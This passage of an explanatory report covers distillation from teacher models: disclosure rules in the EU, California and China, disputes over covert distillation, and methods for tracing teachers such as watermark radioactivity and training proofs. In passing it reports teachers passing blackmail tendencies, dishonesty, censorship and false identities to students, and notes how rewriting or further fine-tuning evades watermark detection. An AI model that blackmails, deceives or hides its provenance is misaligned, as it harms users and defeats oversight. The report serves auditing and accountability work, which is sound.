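The third teacher is an in-house version of a trusted teacher for sensitive prompts. It supplied a third of the examples but very little of the text, because its answers were on average less than a twentieth as long as the science teacher's. Most of the text the student learned from therefore came from a teacher that Microsoft had rewarded mainly for correct answers. Microsoft AI reports that this balance did not harm helpfulness or safety in practice, and it added a final round of reinforcement learning for safety and style.

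In-house scoring models can miss problems as well. Microsoft trained its reward model, which predicts human preferences, only on judgements from people. But in one audit the model gave at least 3 out of 5 to 87.8 per cent of the answers that broke Microsoft's own safety policies. Microsoft dealt with this by giving the lowest possible reward to any answer that its safety judge rejects. A developer who exempted all in-house models from vetting could easily have missed the fault.

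So Microsoft's rule keeps out other companies' traits but still lets its own pass from model to model. Huang, a commentator on AI agents, similarly notes that the rule covers other people's models, not distillation as a technique. A company that teaches with its own models does have their weights, their training data and the prompts they ran with, so it can test them more thoroughly than any outsider could and retrace its steps when something goes wrong.

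Other developers also train on their own models' output. According to Bouchard, Meta distilled Llama 4 from a larger Llama, and Alibaba's report on Qwen3 describes passing abilities from its stronger models to weaker ones. Anthropic's repair of Claude Opus 4 shows why it helps to keep an older model whose history the company knows.

### Commercial limits on distillation

Safety rules about teacher models protect the student's developer from traits it doesn't want, while commercial rules protect the teacher's maker from competitors who would copy its work. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use set commercial rules by restricting customers from using the models' outputs to build competing models.

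The dispute between the United States and China in 2026 is about commercial distillation. In February, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek staff had found ways around its access limits to collect its models' output. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security, an online legal journal. The US government made its own accusation in April.

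In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, an advisory from September 2026, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, in breach of the providers' terms. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but object that the companies copied restricted abilities and so saved time and money. The advisory's summary describes harm to American companies and American technological leadership, and does not mention inherited traits.

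China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, published in the state-run Global Times, Chen and Li (2026) quote a ministry spokesperson who described distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies also use. The spokesperson threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese firms.

Commercial and safety rules can conflict over whether to use a given teacher. A frontier model from Anthropic or OpenAI has probably been tested far more than most open models, but its terms forbid competitors to train on its outputs. Developers can freely use an open model with a permissive licence, even though it may have had hardly any testing. Following the terms of use therefore keeps a company within its contracts but doesn't vet the teacher.

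Commercial enforcement may make provenance harder to track, because a company that distils in secret has a strong reason not to record its teachers. NSA, CISA and FBI describe intermediaries that strip out information about users, and a grey market of proxy services ("transfer stations") that makes requests harder to trace. If the agencies are right, anyone who trains on answers from Qwen or DeepSeek models may also be training indirectly on answers from Claude or GPT, with no document to show it. The request that providers secretly alter their answers adds another unknown, since the altered text could end up in models several steps removed from the company it was meant to hinder.

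A company that depends on a teacher somebody else controls may also lose access to it. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, argued in April that distilled models may not keep their abilities as companies get better at detecting and blocking distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Kratsios is a party to the dispute, but any company whose next model needs the same teacher would have to take his prediction seriously.

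### The case against strict rules

The most obvious objection to banning outside teachers is that few companies could afford to train without them. A company that starts from another model's written reasoning begins reinforcement learning with a model that already reasons fairly well. Microsoft AI started without borrowed reasoning, and describes keeping long training runs stable as a central challenge. Its largest reinforcement learning job used 4,864 advanced chips, 4,096 of them just to generate attempts. Bouchard argues that early attempts are worse without borrowed reasoning, so the rewards are noisier and the run has more ways to fail.

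The evidence on lost capability is harder to interpret. By Microsoft AI's own figures, MAI-Thinking-1 scored 97.0 per cent on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, against 95.6 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. On SWE-Bench Verified, which tests repairs to real software, it scored 73.5 per cent against Sonnet's 79.6. It did much worse on Terminal-Bench 2.0, scoring 46.0 per cent against 59.1, but the company had not trained it on tasks of that kind. Many differences between the two models could explain these gaps. To measure the rule's effect on capability, Microsoft would have to train a second version of its model with outside teachers and compare it with the first.

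The same comparison would show whether the rule has the benefit Microsoft describes. Huang finds it plausible that copied reasoning breaks down under long training, but notes that the report asserts the gain in steerability more than it measures it.

Several experiments also suggest that a ban would often be unnecessary. DeepSeek's censorship did not reach CTGT's student, for example, and Gemma's tendency to blackmail barely reached the pretrained Qwen in the open replication. In other experiments, traits did pass between families, so the results support testing each combination of teacher and student rather than trusting outside teachers in general.

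A strict ban on using other companies' models can also rule out the best repair. Gemini 3 Flash's date confusion went away only when other companies' models answered the prompts about dates. A company that may use only its own models would need an older one without the fault, or people to write the answers. That is easy enough for a few hundred prompts, once somebody has identified them.

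## What laws require developers to disclose about synthetic training data

Microsoft's announcement that it uses no outside teacher models was voluntary, but the European Union requires some disclosure. Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act obliges developers of general-purpose AI models, such as the models behind chatbots, to publish a summary of what they trained each model on, including text that other models wrote. California and China also have disclosure rules related to model-written text.

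Legislators wrote these rules mostly to help copyright holders and consumers. The rules could still be useful for safety if people can use the disclosures to find the student models trained on a teacher model's outputs after someone discovers that the teacher is misaligned.

### The EU template

Developers must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, published in July 2025. Section 2.5 covers synthetic data that a developer made, or paid someone else to make, to train a model directly on another model's outputs. The instructions mention both distillation and AI feedback during reinforcement learning, so a model that only scores answers also counts.

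The developer first ticks yes or no to say whether it used synthetic data, and lists the types of data, such as text or images. It must then name every general-purpose model on the EU market that produced the data, and link to that model's summary if there is one. For any other model, including the developer's own unreleased ones, it only has to give "information about" the model. That includes a general description of the model's training data, but only if the developer knows it and people such as copyright holders need it to exercise their rights.

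EU law requires developers to name the teacher model in the most obvious case. But model-written text can reach a training set in other ways, and the Commission's form covers most of those in other sections.

| How the developer got the text | Section | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Made by or for the developer, with a model on the EU market | 2.5 | The model's name |
| Made by or for the developer, with any other model | 2.5 | Information about the model |
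| A large public dataset | 2.1 | The dataset's name and a link |
| A smaller public dataset | 2.1 | A general description |
| A private dataset from a third party, not made for the developer | 2.2.2 | The dataset's name if it is publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Web pages the developer crawled | 2.3 | The largest domains and a description |

A developer who downloads a public file of DeepSeek R1's answers therefore does not have to name R1, and has to name the file only if it makes up more than 3 per cent of all the public data of that type in the training set. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold is 300 billion tokens. The small Llama that picked up Qwen's denials about China was trained on 20,000 answers. At 1,000 tokens each, those answers would total 20 million tokens, or 1/15,000 of the threshold.

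Section 2.5 also exempts the use of models to clean or enrich data. Microsoft's use of Qwen models to score web pages would probably be exempt. Whether paraphrasing is exempt is less clear. A developer could call it enrichment, although GPT-4.1 nano passed on its preference for dolphins by rewording another model's sentences.

Even when a developer names the teacher, it doesn't have to disclose the teacher's prompt, any adapter, the exact version, the sampling settings, the number of examples or any test results. A student of an owl-loving copy of a model would therefore have the same entry as a student of the ordinary model. To protect trade secrets, the Commission doesn't ask for the exact mix of data sources, only for the total amount of text, in three bands. In *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, Maynard, who collects the summaries, points out that the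 top band, which starts at 10 trillion tokens, includes both a small open model and several frontier models.

### Using the summaries for a recall

The form has no field for a teacher's own teachers, but a reader can sometimes find them in the teacher's own summary. If the five invented models from the recall example are all on the EU market, then B's summary names A, and D's summary names B and E. C's summary also names B, in a separate field for models that a developer has modified.

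These links lead from a student model to its teacher, but a recall starts with the teacher and has to find its students. Someone who learns that A is misaligned would have to read every published summary to find those that mention A, then read them all again for B. Maynard notes that there is no official registry of summaries, and each company publishes its own wherever it likes. A registry that people could search by teacher would make this much easier without requiring developers to disclose anything new.

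The summaries can also easily leave gaps in the chain, because B's developer can describe A without naming it if A is not on the EU market. Developers must update a summary when they train the model further on new data, every six months or sooner if the change is significant, but they don't have to update it when someone finds a fault in a teacher.

The Commission's reasons for the form explain some of these gaps. Most of the reasons concern copyright, data protection, consumer rights and the diversity of the data. The Commission discusses distillation under competition, saying that knowing which models were used to train others may help companies understand how their own models have been used. It mentions safety only as one of the things academic researchers might study with the summaries.

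### Deadlines and fines

Developers have had to publish a summary for each new model since 2 August 2025. For models that were on the EU market before then, they have until 2 August 2027. The later deadline matters for tracing teachers because some of the most widely used ones, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek's R1, came out in the first half of 2025. Developers may leave out information about an older model if they can't recover it, but they must explain the gap.

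The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rule since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines. The maximum fine is 15 million euros or, for companies with a worldwide annual turnover above 500 million euros, 3 per cent of that turnover. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), companies can also be fined for giving the Commission inaccurate information.

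Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* says that officials asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Some of these companies had not published a summary. A company that ignores a request can receive a second one, and then a fine.

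The AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly, but the Commission says it will not check whether particular content was in the training data. Outsiders can't check that either, so a false "no" in the synthetic data section would be hard to detect.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) comes fairly close to what the Commission asked for. OpenAI says it generated synthetic data with its own models, "including GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4". If someone proved that GPT-5.5 was misaligned, a reader of the summary would know that GPT-6 Astra had trained on its output.

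The other two names are less useful. GPT-5.6 comes in at least three versions (Luna, Sol and Terra), and OpenAI does not say which wrote the data. The word "including" also means that OpenAI may have used other models that it did not list. In the next field, OpenAI says that it used "specialized internal and third-party models" for subjects, languages and tasks where data is scarce, without naming them. This may be enough to comply, because the form requires names only for general-purpose models on the market. But a reader can't tell which other companies' models helped train GPT-6 Astra, and the listed uses include reasoning and safety examples.

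Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 does not name the models that generated its synthetic training data. In the field for model names, Anthropic listed only speech-to-text models, large language models and vision-language models. In the next field, it added that some of the data came from unreleased Anthropic models. One dataset had made the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, but the summary does not show whether Opus 4.7 generated any of the training data for Opus 5.

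### How researchers graded the summaries

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) tests the quality of the summaries by breaking the form down into 242 questions, 28 of which concern synthetic data and other sources. The paper scores each answer 0, 0.5 or 1, weights it by importance, and combines the results into one score for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and one for usefulness (whether people can find and understand it).

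A search in January 2026 found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. It found four from smaller developers, and a Microsoft document about its Phi-4 model that resembled the form but was not presented as a summary.

| Model | Overall transparency (%) | Overall usefulness (%) | Transparency on synthetic and other data (%) | Usefulness on synthetic and other data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
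| Apertus | 92.9 | 97.1 | 100 | Not applicable |
| Bielik | 88.0 | 71.1 | 100 | 100 |
| Bria 3.2 | 87.0 | 94.7 | 100 | Not applicable |
| SmolLM3-3B | 82.5 | 86.0 | 60 | 0 |
| Phi-4 | 33.3 | 24.5 | 8.9 | 0 |

These scores measure how well a developer filled in the form, not how much a reader learns about the teachers. Blankvoort and colleagues count only the questions that apply, so a developer who reports no synthetic data can get full marks, as Apertus and Bria probably did. Hugging Face, which made SmolLM3, scored zero for usefulness partly because it left out the field for models on the market and put the information in the next field, where someone tracing a teacher could still have found it.

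The method has some weaknesses. One person scored each summary and another checked the scores, so the two did not grade independently. The researchers also marked developers down for leaving optional fields empty, so a developer can comply with the law and still lose points. Nobody compared the developers' answers with the training data.

The larger companies published their summaries later. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the Trinity researchers' group, AI Accountability Lab, gave most summaries a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. The lab found unclear wording about synthetic data even though the form has explicit fields for it. The lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, later included 80 summaries, but the lab could not find summaries for another 46 models that it believes need one.

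Overall grades hide large differences in what developers disclose about teacher models. AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives Anthropic 51 per cent for transparency on synthetic and other data, while the lab's *GPT-5.6 Luna* gives OpenAI 93 per cent for the same section. Yet both developers' summaries get D+ overall for usefulness, and their overall transparency grades are C and C+.

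The missing summaries include one for OpenAI's GPT-OSS, which generated some of the K2 Team's mathematics solutions. The lab's list also has no summary from Alibaba, whose Qwen3-32B generated the rest. Readers therefore can't use the list to find out which models, if any, generated training data for GPT-OSS or Qwen3-32B.

### What regulators can see

The Commission also offers developers a voluntary Code of Practice for meeting their other duties under the AI Act. Its transparency chapter contains a documentation form that signatories fill in and keep, with most of the answers intended only for regulators. The form covers how the developer obtained its training data, including the models and methods it used to generate synthetic data. It is broader than the public summary because its coverage doesn't depend on whether the generating model is on the market. It has no separate fields for the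 teacher's prompt or exact weights, so developers largely decide how much detail to give.

Developers don't send in the form automatically. According to an analysis by Joel Christoph of the Harvard Kennedy School, summarised in the EU AI Act Newsletter, Article 91 lets the AI Office demand technical documentation and Article 92 lets it commission independent evaluations of a model. If the AI Office learned that a teacher model was misaligned, it could ask every developer whether they had used it, without needing a central database. But it would need to know whom to ask, and the answers would be only as reliable as each developer's records.

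Some developers have not signed the code, and according to Blankvoort and colleagues, xAI signed only the part on security, not the transparency chapter. The AI Act still requires such companies to document where their data came from. But it exempts most free and open-source models from this duty, unless they are powerful enough to pose what the law calls systemic risk. Developers of exempt models must still publish the training data summary, but may have no further documentation for the AI Office to request. This gap matters because open models are often used to generate training data for other models.

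### California, China and the United States

California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets, including the sources or owners of the datasets and whether the datasets contain copyrighted or personal information. The only thing developers must disclose about synthetic data is whether they used it. They may explain why they needed it, but don't have to say which model produced it.

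The legal definition is also narrow, covering a process that starts from "seed data" and produces artificial data with some of the same statistical characteristics. This describes imitation medical records better than a teacher model's answers to questions, so a developer might reasonably think that ordinary distillation falls outside it. A reader could then identify the teacher only if the developer chose to list it as a source.

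Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, groups the Californian and European rules together and argues that the summaries they require leave out the practices and reasoning that shape a dataset. This criticism applies especially to synthetic data, where the hidden choices include which teacher model to use, how to prompt it and which answers to keep.

China's rules on labelling AI-generated content, in force since 1 September 2025, instead require AI service providers to mark the output itself, with a visible label for readers and a hidden one in the file's metadata. The hidden label contains a statement that the content is AI-generated, the provider's name or code, and a reference number for the content. It identifies the company but not the model, so it would not distinguish DeepSeek's R1 from its V4 Flash. The provider might be able to look up the reference number,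 but someone training a model usually copies the text out of the file without the metadata.

EU law includes a similar duty to put machine-readable marks on AI output, which legislators postponed to 2 December 2026, according to McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up*. Both rules are meant to show people when content is AI-generated. Marks that survive copying could help developers keep unidentified model-written text out of a web crawl, but developers could not use them to trace text to a teacher model unless the marks also identified the model.

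In the United States, members of Congress have focused on the nationality of the company that made a model. The No Adversarial AI Act, as introduced in June 2025, would have a federal council list AI systems developed by foreign adversaries, including China, and would stop federal agencies from buying them in most cases. A model that an American company trained on Qwen's answers would probably not be listed. Agencies that also wanted to avoid inherited traits would have to ask sellers which teacher models they had used.

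## Checking from outside which teacher was used

An agency that asks a seller which teacher models it used needs a way to check the answer, because the seller may have lost the records, bought data from a supplier who hid its source, or lied. The results of a check depend mostly on access. A checker who has the training text can try to recognise the model that wrote it, while one who has only the finished student must look for traces that the teacher left in its behaviour. A developer who wants outsiders to trust its records can also produce evidence during training.

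### Recognising the model that wrote a text

Models differ in their choice of words, and a classifier can learn the differences from examples. Armstrong's classifier counted single words and pairs of words, and it identified which of seven models had written nearly all of the original passages about financial risk. Translating a passage into another language and back barely affected accuracy, which stayed at 96.7 per cent, but paraphrasing and restyling lowered it much more. A neural classifier did even worse on restyled text, at 9.4 per cent, below the 14 per cent expected from guessing.

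A checker could make fewer mistakes by accepting fewer answers. Armstrong let the classifier return a list of possible sources, long enough to include the right one about 95 per cent of the time on ordinary text, and counted it as an answer only if it had one entry.

| Passages | Classifier gave one source (%) | Classifier gave one source and it was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.7 | 0.4 |
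| Paraphrased | 5.8 | 0.3 |
| Restyled as company filings | 54.7 | 40.8 |

On paraphrased text the classifier almost always declined to answer, which is what a checker would want. On restyled text it gave a single answer more than half the time, and about three in four of those answers were wrong.

Rewriting also changes which model is useful to identify. Armstrong counted the original writer as the correct answer. But when GPT-4.1 nano paraphrased another model's sentences, the student picked up GPT-4.1 nano's preference. A classifier that named the rewriter would fail Armstrong's test but still help someone tracing a trait.

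When a file mixes text from several models, a small share from any one of them is hard to detect. Suppose a file holds 100,000 passages from six permitted models, and the classifier mislabels 1.3 per cent of them, spreading its errors evenly over the other names. It would attribute about 217 passages to a seventh, banned model that wrote none of them. If the banned model had written 200 of the passages, the count would be about 410. A checker who knew the error rate exactly could tell these cases apart, but the error rate shifts with subject and style.

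The real source may also be a model that the classifier has never seen. Armstrong measured the chance that a text from such a model looks less familiar than a text from a known one. Leaving out each of the seven models in turn gave values between 0.77 and 0.99, and five further models gave 0.97 to 0.99. A checker could therefore often tell that an unfamiliar model wrote a text, but not which model it was.

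Checking an existing record is easier than identifying the teacher without one. If the record gives the model, the prompts and the sampling settings, the checker can have that model answer the same prompts again, then train a classifier to tell the new answers from the supplied ones. The classifier should do no better than guessing if the record is complete. If it does much better, the record probably omits something, such as an adapter or a line of the system prompt. Word counts alone were enough to distinguish Dang and colleagues' deletion-prone teacher from the original model, but harmless control teachers wrote in a similar style. A mismatch therefore shows that the record is wrong but doesn't show that the teacher is dangerous. A match is weak evidence that the record is right when the actual teacher may differ from the recorded one only by something as faint as a slight preference for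 certain numbers.

Agents can also be identified by their actions. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) compared ten coding agents, each made of a model and the software that gives it tools. It represented each log as a sequence of steps such as searching, editing and running tests. A classifier identified the right agent for 85.7 per cent of new logs, compared with 11.1 per cent for guessing. But some of these habits come from the surrounding software. On a scale from 0 (the same mix of actions) to 1 (no actions in common), the difference between one model's actions in two different sets of software was 0.53. A known model could therefore go unrecognised when it runs with new tools.

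### Watermarks that pass into a student

A provider can make its model's text easier to recognise with a *watermark*, a pattern in word choice that only someone with a secret key can detect. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues found in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) that students trained on watermarked text pick up a faint version of the pattern, an effect they call *radioactivity*.

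In the main watermark design, the key and the previous two tokens determine which quarter of the vocabulary is "green" for each new token. The model is then made more likely to choose a green token. The selection changes with every pair of preceding tokens, so readers notice nothing. Someone with the key can recreate the selections and count the green tokens. Text unrelated to the watermark should be about 25 per cent green. If 12 out of 20 tokens are green instead of the expected 5, the *p-value*, which is the probability of getting at least that many by chance, is about 0.0009.

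The pattern is much weaker in a student, so detecting it takes many more tokens. For example, 26 per cent of a student's tokens might be green.

| Tokens scored | Green tokens expected by luck | Green tokens found | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 250 | 260 | 0.24 |
| 10,000 | 2,500 | 2,600 | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 25,000 | 26,000 | 2 × 10⁻¹³ |

The same one-point excess of green tokens is almost no evidence in 1,000 tokens but very strong evidence in 100,000. The calculation assumes that each token is an independent draw, an assumption that easily fails over large counts. A model repeats phrases, so one green choice may appear hundreds of times. It also copies from its prompt, so if the auditor's prompt contains watermarked text, the copies will be green too. Sander and colleagues therefore count each combination of tokens once and ignore any whose context already appeared in the prompt.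 When they tested models through an API with only the first precaution, the average p-value for models not trained on watermarked text was below 10⁻³⁰. With both precautions it was 0.42, close to the ideal 0.5.

*How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) explains that the calculation holds only if the watermark acts on each token separately. Under other designs, a model that writes like the teacher can pick green tokens too often without having trained on the teacher's text.

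In a 2024 test on a student with open weights, the auditor fed the student new watermarked text from the teacher and scored its prediction for each next token. The p-value fell below 10⁻⁵ even when only 5 per cent of the student's training text was watermarked. When the auditor could see only the student's answers through an API, the share had to be about 10 per cent.

Auditing has since become harder. The 2024 watermark changed the model's probabilities, while newer ones leave them unchanged and use the key only to make the random choice between plausible words. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes one of these, based on Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Claude models launched in the EU since 2 August 2026 mark their text from launch.

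Such watermarks still reach students. In *TextSeal* (2026), a small Qwen model trained on mathematical reasoning from a DeepSeek model picked up all three watermarks that the researchers tried, including SynthID. The smallest p-value was 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹⁰. However, the researchers fed the student the same texts it had trained on, which an outside auditor rarely has. The false alarm rate on a million Wikipedia passages was no higher than stated, but that test was for detecting watermarked text, not students trained on it.

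### Finding the watermark through an API

Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, built a test that needs only the student's answers. It works in four steps:

1. The auditor asks the student about 1,900 questions in one subject, and computes the direction in which training on its answers would push the weights of a small reference model.
2. The teacher answers other questions in that subject under its real key and under 999 decoy keys that it has never used in its service. The auditor computes a direction for each key.
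3. The auditor removes whatever the directions share with those of ordinary models that have no link to the teacher.
4. The auditor ranks the 1,000 keys by how closely their directions match the student's.

If the student never trained on the teacher's text, the real key is no different from a decoy and comes first about once in a thousand tests. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of decoys that match at least as well) / 1,000

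so four decoys ahead of the real key give 0.005. The false-positive rate follows from the ranking and does not depend on any assumption about how tokens behave.

The researchers trained 1,200 students from 24 different starting models. With a watermark that depends on one preceding token, the new test found 79 per cent of the students at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, compared with 29 per cent for the 2024 API test. With three preceding tokens, the new test found 45 per cent and the API test found 1.3 per cent. Most of the students the new test missed had not learned the mathematics either. The API test did better on a few of these, so an auditor has reason to run both.

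Changes to the student after distillation can affect detection more than the choice of test does. The table gives results for one small Qwen model and the one-token watermark, at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent.

| What changed | Students detected (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 |
| Weights stored at 8-bit precision | 100 |
| Further reinforcement learning | 100 |
| Further fine-tuning on multilingual mathematics | 16 |
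| Further fine-tuning on general reasoning | 1 |
| Auditor asked about code, not mathematics | 5 |

Fine-tuning on general reasoning reduced detection to chance and made the student slightly better at mathematics. A test that used open weights and the original training text still found the trace in the weights of 82 per cent of these students. Rewriting the teacher's answers before training has a similar effect. The last row shows that a clean result in one subject is almost no evidence about the others.

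For anyone worried about inherited traits, the test's most serious weakness is that it can miss a teacher that produced only a small share of the data. With a three-token watermark, the test did no better than chance when 10 per cent or less of the 1,900 training examples had the watermark. But in Google DeepMind's experiments, Gemini's answers to 89 prompts out of 10,000 were enough to increase blackmail.

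Even when a test has a low false-positive rate, many of the models it flags can be false alarms if few models trained on the teacher. Suppose an auditor screens 1,000 models, 10 of which trained on the teacher. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the new test would find about 9 of the 10 and flag about 10 others, so roughly half the flagged models would be false alarms. At 0.1 per cent, it would find about 8 and flag about one other.

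A positive result also gives less information than a provenance record should. Anthropic's key can show whether Claude was probably involved in a text, but not which Claude model was used, what the prompt was, or whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. Watermarks are sparse in code and factual text, where there are few free choices, and a complete rewrite removes them. Because watermarks are added during sampling, anyone who runs an open model on their own computers can leave them out.

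Models that only score answers can also leave a mark on the students they train. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), a judge's scores followed a secret code, and the student came to favour certain forms of answer and ways of solving problems without seeing any text from the judge. The mark was still detectable after further training, though targeted removal weakened it. Such a mark could reveal an undeclared judge, but only if the judge's owner had built in the code beforehand.

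### Testing a student without a watermark

Most existing models were trained on text without watermarks, so auditors need other evidence. *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (2026) describes a test that uses two groups of comparison models, one fine-tuned on the teacher's answers and the other on reference answers to the same questions. A model that learned from the teacher should give the teacher's wording a higher probability than a model that learned an equally good solution from elsewhere. The auditor then checks which group the suspect model resembles.

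The two groups separated completely, but the number of comparison models limits how precisely the false-positive rate can be estimated. With 20 models that never saw the teacher, the estimate can only move in steps of 5 per cent. Even if none of the 20 is wrongly flagged, the true rate could still be as high as 14 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. The comparison models also have to resemble the suspect. A student of a different model whose writing is similar to the teacher's might be wrongly flagged if the comparison group contains no such student.

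A related test tries to identify which examples a model learned from. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a score of 0.855 on S1, a set of reasoning examples. The score is the chance that the test ranks an example from the training set above one from outside it. Five older methods scored between 0.435 and 0.474, slightly worse than guessing. An auditor could use such a test to check a suspected dataset, but it ranks about one pair in seven wrongly, which is too often to support an accusation based on a single example.

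Whether two models share a base is a separate question that is important for subliminal learning. If both sets of weights are public, an auditor can nearly settle it by subtracting the base from the tuned model and counting the independent directions in the difference. The rank of a LoRA change limits that number. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, the difference has 8 directions, while two unrelated matrices would normally give 4,096. Separately pretrained models would essentially never match this way by accident. Rounding the weights makes the count less clear, and full fine-tuning changes every direction, though usually by small amounts. The method cannot detect links through data.

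Without the weights, an auditor has to compare behaviour. Oderinwale found that a coding agent distilled from Claude 3.7 Sonnet differed from its teacher by 0.25 on the same scale of action habits, while models from one family but different generations differed by 0.52. Both teacher and student had an unusual tendency to create a file and then immediately run a test. This result covers only one pair of models and has no false-positive rate, so it doesn't show how often two unrelated agents come that close.

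### What a model calls itself

The name a chatbot gives itself is weak evidence of whether it was distilled from another company's model, though people often take it as proof when the name is another company's. In the open replication of Google DeepMind's experiment, the Qwen student stayed just as negative after it stopped calling itself Gemma, so an auditor who relied on the name it gave would have cleared a student that still had its teacher's trait. Developers also remove such names for ordinary reasons, as the Olmo 3 team did.

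A model can call itself GPT or Claude even if neither was its teacher. Dong and colleagues' student models learned to do so from a Qwen teacher with a false identity. A model can also learn a false name from chat transcripts on the web.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 per cent of a teacher's students use its name, and 10 per cent of other models do so because of web text. An auditor who starts with a 10 per cent suspicion and hears the name should raise it to

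0.1 × 0.3 / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.25

or 25 per cent. That is a reason to run a better test, and little more.

### Signed records and training proofs

The tests described so far try to reconstruct what a developer did. An *attestation* is instead a signed statement from the developer that others can check for tampering. Signing the provenance record and publishing a hash of the dataset before training would stop the developer from substituting a cleaner file afterwards, but it would not show that the training run used the hashed dataset.

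Akgül and colleagues built a system that can prove a model was trained on a declared dataset. The developer first commits to the dataset by publishing a hash of it, along with each part's source and licence. During training, a program produces a cryptographic proof for every step, showing that the change in the weights follows from the committed data, the declared settings and the previous weights. The system then combines these proofs into one for the whole run. The proofs are *zero-knowledge*, which means that anyone can check them without seeing the data.

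For LoRA fine-tuning at ranks 8 and 16, with 2,048 tokens, each step took 16.8 to 31.2 seconds to prove. The final proof is 4 to 6 megabytes and takes less than a fifth of a second to check. Proved one after another, 3,000 steps would take 14 to 26 hours, and a million would take between six months and a year. The proofs also require simplified arithmetic, which raised the model's perplexity by 2 to 3 per cent. The system handles small fine-tuning runs on a public base model, but not pretraining, where a developer trains all the weights on trillions of tokens.

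Such a proof would show which base model the student started from and that the run used no data outside the commitment, both of which are hard to establish with outside tests. But it wouldn't show which model generated the data. If a team generates a dataset with a banned model A and labels it as the work of model B, the proof is still valid, because the team did train on that dataset. A check for data from A would find no violations, because the system can only check the label.

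The missing link between a text and its teacher has to be recorded when the teacher writes the text. The teacher could run in a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a chip that can sign a statement about which code it ran. The chip could in principle sign each batch of text together with hashes of the weights and the prompt. A company that sells access to a closed model could sign its answers in a similar way. Anthropic already attaches signed notes to images and some other files from Claude, but its text gets only the watermark. Changing a single character also invalidates a signature, so every program that later filters or rewrites the text would have to sign its own step. Akgül and colleagues caution that trusted hardware alone cannot establish which data a developer used for training, and they combine it with proofs.

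### Which rules someone could enforce

How well a rule about teachers works depends on who controls the text before training.

| Source of the text | Rule that someone could enforce | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory's own pipeline | Only approved teachers, with exact weights and prompts | The laboratory |
| A supplier under contract | Only the declared teacher, with reruns allowed | The buyer |
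| An open dataset | No dataset without a complete record | The hosting site, a conference or the user |
| Scraped web text | No text that a detector flags, or none after a certain date | The developer who trains on it |

A laboratory can enforce the strictest rule by having the system that generates the text write and sign the record, and having the training software refuse any file without one. This can miss text that enters another way, such as chatbot answers an employee pastes in. Outsiders still depend on the laboratory's honesty, though the risk of an EU fine for inaccurate information gives it a reason to be careful. Microsoft, for example, can check its own claim that it doesn't distil from other laboratories. Others could search its model for watermarks, but this wouldn't detect text that providers generated before they began watermarking.

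A buyer has less control than a laboratory but can set conditions before paying. The contract can require the teacher's hash, the prompts, the random seeds and the rejected examples, and let the buyer rerun a sample. This works best with an open-weight teacher. With a closed one, the buyer needs the provider's help, because only the provider knows exactly which version answered. Contracts for human-written text need checks too, since Sander and colleagues note that paid crowd workers have used ChatGPT for their tasks. A buyer can refuse data that doesn't match, but a simple comparison of styles could miss the mismatch if the supplier rewrote everything with another model.

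A hosting site could reject open datasets that don't name a teacher or prompt, much as NeurIPS requires metadata from its authors. Neither the site nor the conference can easily tell whether the information is true. But anyone can test the text, and a provider with the key to its watermark can look for the watermark directly in the file, which is far easier than finding its trace in a student model. A cautious user could accept only datasets whose declared teacher is an open model, then rerun some of the prompts. That would exclude much of what is available, including datasets whose authors were honest but kept poor notes.

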